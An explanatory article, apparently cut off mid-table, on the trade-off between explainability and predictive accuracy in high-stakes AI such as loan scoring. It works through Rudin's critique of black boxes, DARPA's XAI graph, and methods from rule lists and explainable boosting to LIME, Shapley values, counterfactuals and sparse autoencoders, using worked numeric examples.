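# Explainability and predictive accuracy in high-stakes AI decision systems

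## What a black-box model is and why it resists inspection

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate patients' risks, and some courts consult them before granting bail or parole. Often nobody outside the company that built a model can follow how it turns a person's record into a score, and sometimes nobody inside the company can either. People have been trying to make these scores understandable for at least thirty years, though the name "explainable AI" dates from about 2016.

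Suppose a bank turns down a homeowner who wants a line of credit secured on her house. Its model took 23 numbers from her credit file, including the age of her oldest account, and returned a probability that she would fall at least 90 days behind on her payments within two years. The US credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 real, anonymised applications like hers, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) uses them to build a loan model.

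A bank could tell a rejected applicant that her risk was above its limit, which would be true but wouldn't help her. It could print the formula, if it is short enough to read, or run a second program on the model and send her a list of likely reasons. US regulations require lenders to send a notice with reasons whenever they refuse consumer credit, and FICO's blog describes the lack of transparency as "particularly acute" in lending for this reason.

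### The terms

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. This definition comes from the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that such models should not be used for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can change the course of somebody's life. Lending qualifies because a refusal can determine whether a person buys a house or starts a business, but choosing which advertisement to show does not. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) also exempt most tasks in which a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

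An interpretable model is one that its makers build in a restricted form so that people can read how it reaches its output. What counts as readable varies by field, and Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition. For tables of records the usual restriction is on size, and programmers can write it into the training itself. The computer then searches among lists of if-then rules for the one that makes this sum smallest:

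share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Lenders often also want a guarantee that the estimated risk never falls when a risk factor gets worse.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training, for instance by fitting a simpler model to the original model's outputs. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and it can match the outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a simple rule that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A black defendant would then be told that the model predicted his re-arrest because of his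 race, which the model never received. Rudin also argues that no explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful, since a perfect one would make the model unnecessary. This argument holds for explanations of a whole model, but it is weaker against a statement about a single decision, which can be exactly true of that decision without describing the rest of the model's behavior.

Explainability, the broader term, is the degree to which people can get a correct and understandable account of a model's output, either from the model's own structure or from a post-hoc explanation.

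Predictive accuracy is how well a model's outputs match real outcomes on cases that its makers kept out of the training data. There are several ways to measure it, and they can disagree. Take four past borrowers:

| Borrower | Model's estimate of default risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | defaulted |
| Ben | 40% | defaulted |
| Carla | 60% | repaid |
| Dev | 10% | repaid |

If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 50%, it gets Ana and Dev right and the other two wrong, so the share correct is two in four. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. Ana and Ben defaulted and Carla and Dev repaid, which makes four pairs to compare. Ana scores above both Carla and Dev, and Ben scores above Dev but below Carla, so three of the four pairs are in the right order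 and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lowering the cutoff to 30% raises the share correct to three in four but doesn't change the AUC.

### Where the opacity comes from

Some models are opaque only because the companies that own them keep them secret. A borrower who looks up her credit score may find praise for using little of her available credit, next to a warning that having fewer than five open accounts makes her look risky. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives this pair of notices as an example of explanations that seem to contradict each other. Both may be true of the formula, but she cannot see how they combine, so she does not know whether to open more accounts and borrow more. Rudin suspects that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US courts, would be quite readable if its owner published it.

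Secrecy can be a worse obstacle than complexity. Outsiders can learn the inputs of a complicated but published model and run test cases through it, but they may be unable to do either with a secret one. Secrecy also encourages complexity, because rivals can work out a short formula from its outputs, which gives the owner a reason to lengthen it. Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a published score. Rudin replies that applicants can raise a well-designed score only by becoming better risks. That standard is hard to meet, because real formulas count things like open accounts, which a borrower can change without becoming any likelier to repay.

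Publication cures secrecy and may leave the homeowner no wiser. Compare two models for her loan, both fully public. The first is a list of three rules, adapted from an example of Rudin's:

- If the credit history is short and at least one past account went bad, refuse.
- Otherwise, if at least four past accounts went bad, refuse.
- Otherwise, if there is a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments, refuse.

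Any applicant who matches no rule gets the loan. If the homeowner has four bad accounts and a long history, the bank refuses her only because of the four bad accounts. She can check that count against her own records and dispute it if the bank has it wrong.

The alternative is an ensemble of 500 decision trees, a common design for data of this kind. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and the ensemble averages or adds up the 500 numbers. If every path through a tree has six questions, each tree contains up to 63 questions and the ensemble up to 31,500. The homeowner's application passes through 3,000 of them. Any single tree is about as easy to read as the rule list, and a person could redo the whole calculation by hand. But the complete answer to her question is now 3,000 comparisons, and there may be no small group of them that decided the result.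 Rudin and colleagues cite an old estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at a time. Large neural networks, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), are even harder to understand.

When inputs interact, a reader cannot total their contributions one by one, as they could in a long model whose inputs contributed separately. Suppose that heavy use of existing credit adds 5 percentage points to the estimated risk of a person with a ten-year credit history, and 20 points for a person with a one-year history. The effect of heavy credit use then cannot be stated without specifying the length of the history. Twenty-three inputs form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples, and a tree that tests six conditions can combine six inputs. A model with interactions can still be transparent. The rule list has two interactions, and Rudin and colleagues recommend rule-based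 models for data with complicated interactions. Each rule shows which inputs it combines, whereas the ensemble's interactions are scattered over hundreds of trees and not listed anywhere.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate numbers. Training adjusts how the network computes these numbers only to reduce error, and nobody decides what they stand for, so even a small network can be hard to inspect. The loan model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* has the outline of a small two-layer network, but every intermediate number has a name. Its 23 inputs are divided into ten groups of one to four related items, and each group yields its own small risk score. One score, "Trade Open Time", uses only inputs about the length of the credit history, so a loan officer can look up how the homeowner did on it. In an ordinary network of the same shape,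 each intermediate number would blend all 23 inputs, and there would be no word for the result. With photographs, even the inputs are hard to interpret, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

Models can also learn proxies, inputs that stand in for something else with which they correlate. Training picks up whatever correlates with the outcome, relevant or not. Rudin describes a research team that found its network for reading chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image. The word describes the X-ray machine rather than a medical finding, but hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. A network that relies on it can score well in the hospital that supplied the data and fail in one with different equipment. Similarly, a bank can delete race from its files and still have a model that tracks race through the applicant's neighbourhood.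 A short rule list may contain a proxy too, but an auditor could see the word "neighbourhood" in the rule.

### Two positions on the price

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US military's research agency, is the best-known statement of the belief that accurate models must be opaque. It describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Deep learning (neural networks of many layers) is often the most accurate and least explainable method, while decision trees are often the least accurate and most explainable. The argument for this tension is largely historical. Early AI programs reasoned over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print out their steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The methods that succeeded built their own internal representations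 instead.

A day after the call went out, the programme's manager showed bidders a graph of the tension. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted "Prediction Accuracy" against "Explainability" and placed some fifteen kinds of model between the axes, under the label "notional". In 2019 Gunning and Aha reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again as a "notional graph", but with the softer wording that there "seems to be" a tension. DARPA did not treat the trade-off as unavoidable, and the programme funded methods meant to raise explainability while keeping accuracy high. Later slides on its results, available from the National Academies, describe a technique that uses explanation tools to correct an image classifier's mistakes, under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance".

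Rudin replies that the figure "was not generated by any data", and its axes have no units. It implies an experiment that ran all these methods on one fixed dataset. She doubts that anyone could design a fair one, since it might compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, standing in for interpretable models, with a deep network from 2018. Her larger objection is that real projects do not work on fixed datasets. Analysts use a model's results to find and fix errors in the data, then retrain it, and a readable model makes the errors easier to find. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

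Rudin calls it a myth that a trade-off *necessarily* exists. She makes the claim most firmly for tables whose columns mean something, such as credit files, and more cautiously for images. Rudin and colleagues later granted that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy, but found "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff". She is right that the figure, a sketch without units, cannot show that a trade-off exists, but its defects don't show that there is none. When she writes that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, she is reporting her own experience. One part of her account of how far the belief has spread is also open to question. She writes that a FICO contest on the home-loan data instructed entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task as building models with both high accuracy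 and explainability.

Ten years after the DARPA call, it is still unsettled whether interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, calls it "well-known that interpretability comes at a cost" but finds that cost modest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model, which means the black box ranks 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly. The paper leans towards keeping the black box and explaining it. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects the gap to depend on the data and to widen where inputs are very numerous or patterns are subtle. Interpretable models may also be harder to build, since *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that they need specialist labour before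 they can match a black box. Rudin accepts that they take more expertise and computing time, but thinks this matters little compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

The dispute over the curve is about whether explainability reduces accuracy, which researchers can investigate by scoring models on new cases, without involving users. Whether explanations help the people who receive them is a separate question that requires experiments on people. DARPA planned for evaluators to measure the models' accuracy and then test separately, with users, whether an explanation let them predict what the system would do and perform their own task better. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues pointed out in *It's Just Not That Simple* that both camps simply assume people understand small decision trees and linear formulas better than neural networks. The homeowner's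 bank might find that three rules predict defaults as well as 500 trees do, but that being able to read the rules doesn't improve its loan officers' decisions. Or the trees might predict better, and a post-hoc list of reasons, which leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, might be enough for the homeowner to spot a mistake in her file, provided the list is faithful to the model.

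## How explanations of model decisions are produced

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the bank knows only two things about the homeowner: she earns $40,000 a year and owes $40,000. Its black-box model puts her risk of default at 60%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. Staff can also run the model on made-up applicants, with these results:

| | Owes $10,000 | Owes $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
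| Earns $80,000 | 20% | 35% |
| Earns $40,000 | 30% | 60% |

Low income alone adds 10 percentage points to the lowest estimate and heavy debts alone add 15, but the two together add 40. When only income or only debt changes, the estimate changes linearly between these amounts. These fictional figures are enough to work out by hand what most of the methods would give her.

### Models readable by design

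A point score is a short list of items with a whole number beside each, and the applicant's total converts into a risk. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace the idea back to Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate whether they would succeed on parole. Doctors have scored newborns this way since the 1950s. A bank could use a card with two items:

- Income below $50,000: 2 points
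- Debts above $30,000: 3 points

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points − 4) / 2))

Totals of 0, 2, 3 and 5 points correspond to default risks of 12%, 27%, 38% and 62%. The homeowner has 5 points, and she can see without a calculator that removing either item would bring her risk below 50%. The points add to the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, so a point changes the risk by more percentage points when the risk is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

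Good points are hard to choose from data because they must be whole numbers. Fitting an ordinary regression with a penalty that keeps the list of inputs short, then rounding the weights, can change the model substantially. In an example from Liu and colleagues, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the largest weight shrinks by almost a third and half the inputs drop out. FasterRisk first builds a short list of inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then finds other short lists that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a range of constants (such as the 2 in the formula above) before rounding, and keeps the whole-number version that fits best. The process takes minutes on a laptop and gives the user a collection of cards to choose from.

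Banks traditionally build their cards from a quantity called weight of evidence. They sort each input into bands and compare how common a band is among repayers and defaulters, using the formula in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026):

weight of evidence = ln(share of repayers in the band / share of defaulters in the band)

If 10% of repayers and 30% of defaulters owe more than $30,000, the weight for that debt band is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. A regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient. Finally, the lender rescales the result so that a fixed increase in points doubles the odds of repayment, as *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes. If that increase is 20 points and the coefficient is 1, debts above $30,000 would lower the homeowner's score by about 32 points.

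Such a card shows exactly how much each item lowered her score, but not how the items affect one another. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of available credit gets the same weight in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones. The homeowner's two problems together are worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the card can reflect that only if somebody adds an item for the combination.

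A rule list can state the combination directly:

- If income is below $50,000 and debts are above $30,000, refuse.
- Otherwise, if at least four past accounts went bad, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

A rule list explains a decision about an applicant by giving the first rule she matches. This explanation doesn't show how close she was to a different decision, because a basic rule list doesn't give a probability. It also leaves out the later rules, so if she pays off some debt and no longer matches the first rule, she may still be rejected under the second.

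*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that takes a set of candidate conditions and finds the rule list with the lowest sum of errors and the per-rule penalty λ described earlier. With 100 candidate conditions there are 970,200 ordered lists of three, and the number grows rapidly as lists lengthen, so the program cannot try them all.

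The program relies on the fact that a mistake by an early rule stays a mistake whatever rules follow. Suppose the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and gets 12% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.15. A two-rule beginning that already gets 14% wrong has a total of at least 0.16, so the program discards every list that starts that way. It also drops any rule that decides fewer than 1% of cases, because such a rule cannot reduce the error by as much as its penalty adds. When two beginnings contain the same conditions in a different order, it pursues only the more accurate one. When no lists are left to try, the best list found provably has the lowest possible total.

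On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of people, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof is useful because older methods add conditions one by one without looking ahead and, according to Rudin, might use 200 conditions where five would do. But the proof covers only the training records and the conditions someone supplied, including cut-offs such as $50,000, so it doesn't guarantee the lowest error on new applicants.

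Generalized additive models keep the addition of a point score but replace each item with a curve:

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + … + f₁₂(income, debts) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, f₁ and f₂ are curves that a person can read on a plot, and f₁₂ is an optional surface for a pair of inputs. Suppose the starting value is −1.39, an income of $40,000 adds 0.54, and a debt of $40,000 adds 0.77. The sum is −0.08, which is a risk of 48%, and the bank approves the loan. If the model also includes a pair term of +0.49, the risk rises to 60% and the bank refuses the loan. The homeowner can see the exact values the model added up, and the bank can see how the model treats every level of income and debt.

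The best-known model of this family is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, lay out how the computer fits the curves:

1. It sorts each input into bins that hold about the same number of people.
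2. It grows a small decision tree that may ask only about income, shrinks the tree's predictions to a small fraction (1%, for instance) and adds them to the income curve.
3. It works out what errors remain, grows a tree on debts alone to predict them, and adds a small fraction of that to the debt curve.
4. After the last input it returns to income, and it repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

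Because no tree mixes inputs, the computer can add up all the income trees into one lookup table and all the debt trees into another. Trees in an ordinary ensemble can mix inputs, so nobody can reduce them to a few curves. Training also takes tiny steps and visits the inputs in a fixed order, which makes related inputs share the credit instead of the first one taking it all. The algorithm fits pairs of inputs after the single-input curves. As *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes, the bins turn the curves into steps, so an applicant just over the edge of a bin can get a noticeably different score from one just under it.

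The model leaves out combinations of three or more inputs. It trains somewhat more slowly than comparable black boxes, though each prediction takes only a few look-ups and additions. Other interpretable models can take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for a small structure take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

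Curves and rules don't work for the pixels of a photograph. Suppose the bank also has a network that uses a photograph of the house securing the loan to classify its condition as sound or poor. A prototype network does this by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training images. Rudin describes a version by Chen, Li and colleagues that adds a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of the training images as typical examples, or prototypes, of each class, and the network learns a measure of similarity between image parts. For a new image, the network finds the parts that resemble the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

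Their network for bird photographs recognises a clay-colored sparrow by matching its head, throat, feathers and belly to parts of other sparrow pictures. The homeowner might learn that a patch of her roof has a similarity of 0.9 to a sagging roof in a training photograph, and that this similarity, multiplied by a weight of 2, added 1.8 to the score for "poor". Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these numbers are the calculation itself. They don't show how the two roofs are alike, which could be the sag or merely the colour of the tiles. According to Rudin, prototype networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones, because researchers haven't yet developed the same training tricks for them.

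Unlike a prototype network, which uses pictures, a concept bottleneck model produces explanations in words. One network turns the photograph into estimates for a fixed list of concepts, such as "roof damaged" and "walls cracked". A second, usually simple, model takes only those estimates as input and computes the outcome. The explanation might be that the roof is 80% likely to be damaged and that this accounts for most of the poor rating. This lets people correct a mistake more directly than any other explanation of an image model does. For example, a surveyor who has checked the roof and found no damage can set the 80% to zero, and the model recomputes the rating.

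A model that identifies concepts in a photograph and then bases its prediction on them is expensive to train because people have to label every concept in a large number of photographs. The step from pixels to concepts is still a black box. If the list of concepts omits something that matters, such as the slope of the land, the model either ignores it or encodes it in another concept.

### Explanations added after training

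If the bank keeps its black box, it can still query it. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs nothing more. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed looking for a simple model g that imitates the black box f in the neighbourhood of one applicant. The computer chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered copies z of the applicant's record. The weight π(z) = e^(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs g may use. The program makes thousands of random copies, gets the black box's output for each, picks a handful of inputs and fits a weighted linear formula that uses only those inputs.

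Only two facts in the homeowner's record can be altered, so there are four possible copies, which are the four cells of the table. Her own record gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one changed fact get ½ each, and the copy with both changed gets ¼. The best-fitting formula is then 13%, plus 20 points for low income, plus 25 points for heavy debts. It gives her 58%, compared with the model's 60%, and gives the applicant with neither problem 13%, compared with the model's 20%. The formula differs from the model because it adds two separate effects and cannot reproduce the interaction between them.

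The 20 and 25 also depend on σ. If all four copies count equally, the shares fall to 17.5 and 22.5. If the weights drop off very steeply, the shares approach 25 and 30. Her application doesn't determine which is right, because σ sets how wide a neighbourhood the explanation covers. The formula can also imitate either probabilities or log-odds. Log-odds suit a straight line better because they are unbounded, but, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes, the resulting numbers are further removed from the probability the bank acts on. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random copies introduce uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, because distant copies get little weight.

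Even a rough local formula can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of new posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree ensemble using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

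*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system that uses a local linear formula as the model itself. For each new case, the system finds up to 400 similar training records, uses them to fit a linear correction to a shared linear formula, and predicts with the combined formula. The inputs' contributions therefore add up exactly to the score, which a final step converts into a probability. These contributions don't show how a large neural network decided which records were similar, so an input with a contribution of zero may still have affected that decision.

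Shapley values do not require σ. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here, the members are the facts about the applicant. Shapley values are useful because the simpler method of changing one fact at a time can overstate the facts' combined effect. Raising the homeowner's income to $80,000 lowers her risk by 25 points, and cutting her debts to $10,000 lowers it by 30. These reductions add up to 55 points, but her risk is only 40 points above that of the untroubled applicant. The simpler method can also understate the combined effect. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit file that records the same missed payment twice. Removing either entry changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

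The Shapley method starts from the untroubled applicant and switches to the homeowner's facts one by one, in every possible order:

| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debts first | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The averages add up to 0.40, the whole gap. For n inputs the formula is

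φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of input i, S runs over every group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i.

The weak point is the comparison. Nothing obliges the bank to measure the homeowner against someone who earns $80,000 and owes $10,000. The model approves three of the four applicants in the table, and each gives a different account of her refusal:

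| Compared with an approved applicant who | Income's share | Debts' share |
|---|---|---|
| earns $80,000 and owes $10,000 | 17.5 points | 22.5 points |
| earns $80,000 and owes $40,000 | 25 points | 0 |
| earns $40,000 and owes $10,000 | 0 | 30 points |

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group matters in a simulation of credit files with a known risk formula. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula changed it for only about 7%. In one case, which they picked because it was extreme, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payment was the leading reason in the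 comparison with the random group, where credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour, but credit use became the leading reason in the comparison with the similar group. US rules describe more than one acceptable comparison for the reasons in a refusal notice, so two honest banks with the same model could give the same person different reasons.

Swapping facts between people can also create applicants who cannot exist. The share of credit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so a program that replaces only the balance produces a file whose figures contradict each other. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by moving such fields together as one block, but then they cannot tell which field in the block to name. Researchers have also proved limits on what can be inferred about the model's behaviour from a list of each fact's share in a decision.

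Calculating exact Shapley values for two inputs takes four runs of the model, and each extra input doubles the number. Sudjianto and Burakov's six blocks took 64 runs per comparison applicant, or 3,200 for all 50. The 23 inputs in the full home-loan data would take more than eight million runs for a single comparison. Most software therefore uses a sample of the groups of inputs or, for tree ensembles, a shortcut that uses the trees' structure. Eisenberg and colleagues timed several methods on one predictor that took about 0.027 seconds per case. LIME took around 15 seconds per explanation, and KernelSHAP, a common sampling program for Shapley values, took around 54.

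Explanations can be computed much faster for neural networks, because the calculus used to train them also gives the slope of the output with respect to every input at once. If the bank's model were a neural network, the slopes at the homeowner's position would be 1 percentage point per $1,000 of debt and about 0.6 points per $1,000 of income. These slopes show the effect of a small change, but not how she came to be at 60%. They are useless for an ensemble of trees, because the output of such a model is flat until it jumps.

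For photographs, programs colour each pixel by the size of its slope to produce a heatmap of which parts of the image affect the score. In Rudin's example, a picture of a Siberian husky, the heatmaps for "husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same because both highlight the dog. Similarly, a heatmap of the homeowner's photograph might highlight the roof without showing whether the network treated the roof as good or bad.

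Slopes also mislead when a model is very sure of itself. Once the estimate is near 100%, another $1,000 of debt barely moves it, and debt seems not to matter. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along the whole path from a reference r to the applicant x:

share of input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. Between the untroubled applicant and the homeowner, the effect of the full income gap grows steadily from 10 points to 25, averaging 17.5, and the effect of the debt gap grows steadily from 15 to 30, averaging 22.5. These averages equal the Shapley shares. The two methods agree here because the interaction has a simple form, and they can differ for more complicated models.

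Integrated gradients depend on a reference, just as Shapley values do. People often use an all-black picture as the reference for images, and a pixel that is black in the photograph then gets exactly zero credit for the prediction, however important it is. The method takes fairly little computation, usually tens or hundreds of slope calculations per case. Eisenberg and colleagues ran it on an imitation of their model and found that it added less than a thousandth of a second to each prediction. Setting up the imitation took much longer. Even the quickest post-hoc method needed about 42 seconds for the first 50 cases, nearly all of it for set-up.

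The homeowner may care less about shares than about what would get her the loan. A counterfactual search looks for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to her and just passes, by minimising

distance(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − 0.50)²

with λ large enough to pull the estimate to the cutoff. In her case, debts of $30,000 instead of $40,000 would do it, and so would an income of $56,000 instead of $40,000. If the bank measures distance in dollars, the program reports the first option, since $10,000 is less than $16,000. If it treats a dollar of debt repaid as twice as hard as a dollar of extra income, the program reports the second. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the bank can't know what is easy for whom. One partial remedy is to list several options.

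A counterfactual is short, but it doesn't show how much each fact contributed to the decision or whether the same change would work for a similar applicant. The search for one may also suggest impossible changes, such as being ten years younger, unless the programmer rules them out. How much computation the search takes depends on the model. An applicant can do it in her head with a points-based scorecard, while a neural network must be run many times, using gradients to guide the search. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, so they require trial and error or specialised solvers.

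Some people find precedents easier to judge than numbers, and the bank can look up past borrowers whose records resemble the homeowner's. If it does so after the model has decided, nothing guarantees that those borrowers influenced the decision. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make the past cases part of the calculation. They start from a large network, trained in advance, that reads a table of past cases along with the new one, and they replace its last step with a weighted average:

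estimated risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if that past borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights, which add up to 1, are larger for more similar borrowers. If the homeowner's five nearest matches count equally and three of them defaulted, her predicted risk is 60%. The method also uses a quantity called perplexity to measure how many past cases effectively count. Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, and a loan officer can check five cases in an afternoon. With a perplexity of 2,000, the average would be as hard to inspect as the black box.

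The weights don't show why two borrowers are similar, because the network calculates similarity from a long list of unnamed internal numbers. The method used by Miftachov and colleagues also requires passing the training records through part of the network a second time, so that old and new cases are comparable, which adds some computing time. The bank could hardly show the homeowner other customers' files, so this kind of explanation is mainly for the bank's own staff.

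### Written reasons and internal features

A bank could also give the homeowner's file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The explanation might be that her debts equal a full year's income, leaving little room for another monthly payment. This kind of explanation is easier to read than a formula's output, and it can include information that isn't recorded in a table, such as a letter about a new job.

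A language model generates text one small piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next, and it generates reasons the same way. Reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. When the reasons come first, as a chain of thought, they become part of the input from which the model computes the verdict, so they can affect it. They may still be only a small part of the cause, because the original file is also an input and much of the computation is done in numbers that never become words. Shapley values can be checked by confirming that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, but written reasons have no equivalent check, so experiments are needed to test whether they match what the model does.

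Written reasons cost as much as the additional text, which can run from a sentence to many pages, and they require no access to the model's internals. They are therefore the cheapest explanation to obtain from a very large model.

Other researchers try to read the internal numbers directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers from one layer of the network and predicts a known fact, such as whether a file contains a missed payment. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it.

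A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of facts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers h as a combination of a few patterns d₁, d₂, … from a very long list, and training adjusts both the patterns and their strengths a₁, a₂, … to minimise

|h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)|² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many patterns at once. People, or another language model, then read the passages in which a pattern is strong and name it. One pattern might be strong wherever a text mentions late payments. To test whether that pattern affects the homeowner's verdict, researchers set its strength to zero, run the rest of the network and see if the verdict changes.

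That last step tests a cause, so the method does more than label patterns. But the names are people's interpretations, and a pattern called "late payments" may also respond to late trains. The reconstruction always misses part of h, and whatever it misses remains unnamed. A list of active patterns also doesn't explain how later layers combine them into a refusal. To learn that, researchers have to trace the effects from layer to layer. To find the patterns in the first place, they have to run the network on an enormous amount of text and train a separate autoencoder for each layer they want to study. They also need access to the network's internal numbers, which a bank that rents its language model from another company normally doesn't have.

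## What mathematical results say about the cost of explanation

The mathematical case for a trade-off takes one line. Call the set of all models a bank is willing to consider H, and the interpretable ones among them H_I. The best interpretable model is itself a member of H, so the best model in H does at least as well:

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) builds on this inequality without defining interpretability. It assumes that someone marks each model in H as interpretable or not without looking at the training data, and its conclusions hold whichever models are marked interpretable.

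The inequality doesn't prove that requiring explainability reduces accuracy, because the two errors may be equal. It also compares the best possible models, whereas a bank has only the model that its training program produces from limited records.

### How a restricted model can win

The error of a trained model has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could reach. Estimation error is the additional error that results when training selects a worse model from that class because the sample of past cases was unrepresentative.

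Suppose a bank lends to heavily indebted applicants in ten towns of equal size. Unknown to the bank, 70% of these applicants default in nine of the towns and 40% default in the tenth. Its interpretable class contains two models, one that refuses everyone and one that approves everyone. Its larger class allows a separate decision for each town. With either class, the bank approves applicants if most of the relevant past borrowers repaid and refuses them if most defaulted.

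The best single decision, refusing everyone, is wrong for about 30% of applicants in nine towns and 60% in the tenth, or 33% on average. Deciding separately for each town could lower this to about 31%, by approving applicants in the tenth town only. But if the bank has only three past borrowers per town, there is a 22% chance in each of the first nine towns that most of the three repaid. On average, the bank will approve everyone in about two of those towns and be wrong for 70% of applicants there. If it instead makes a single decision using all 30 borrowers, it will almost always choose correctly to refuse everyone.

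| Share of decisions that are wrong | One decision for all towns | A decision for each town |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 33% | 31% |
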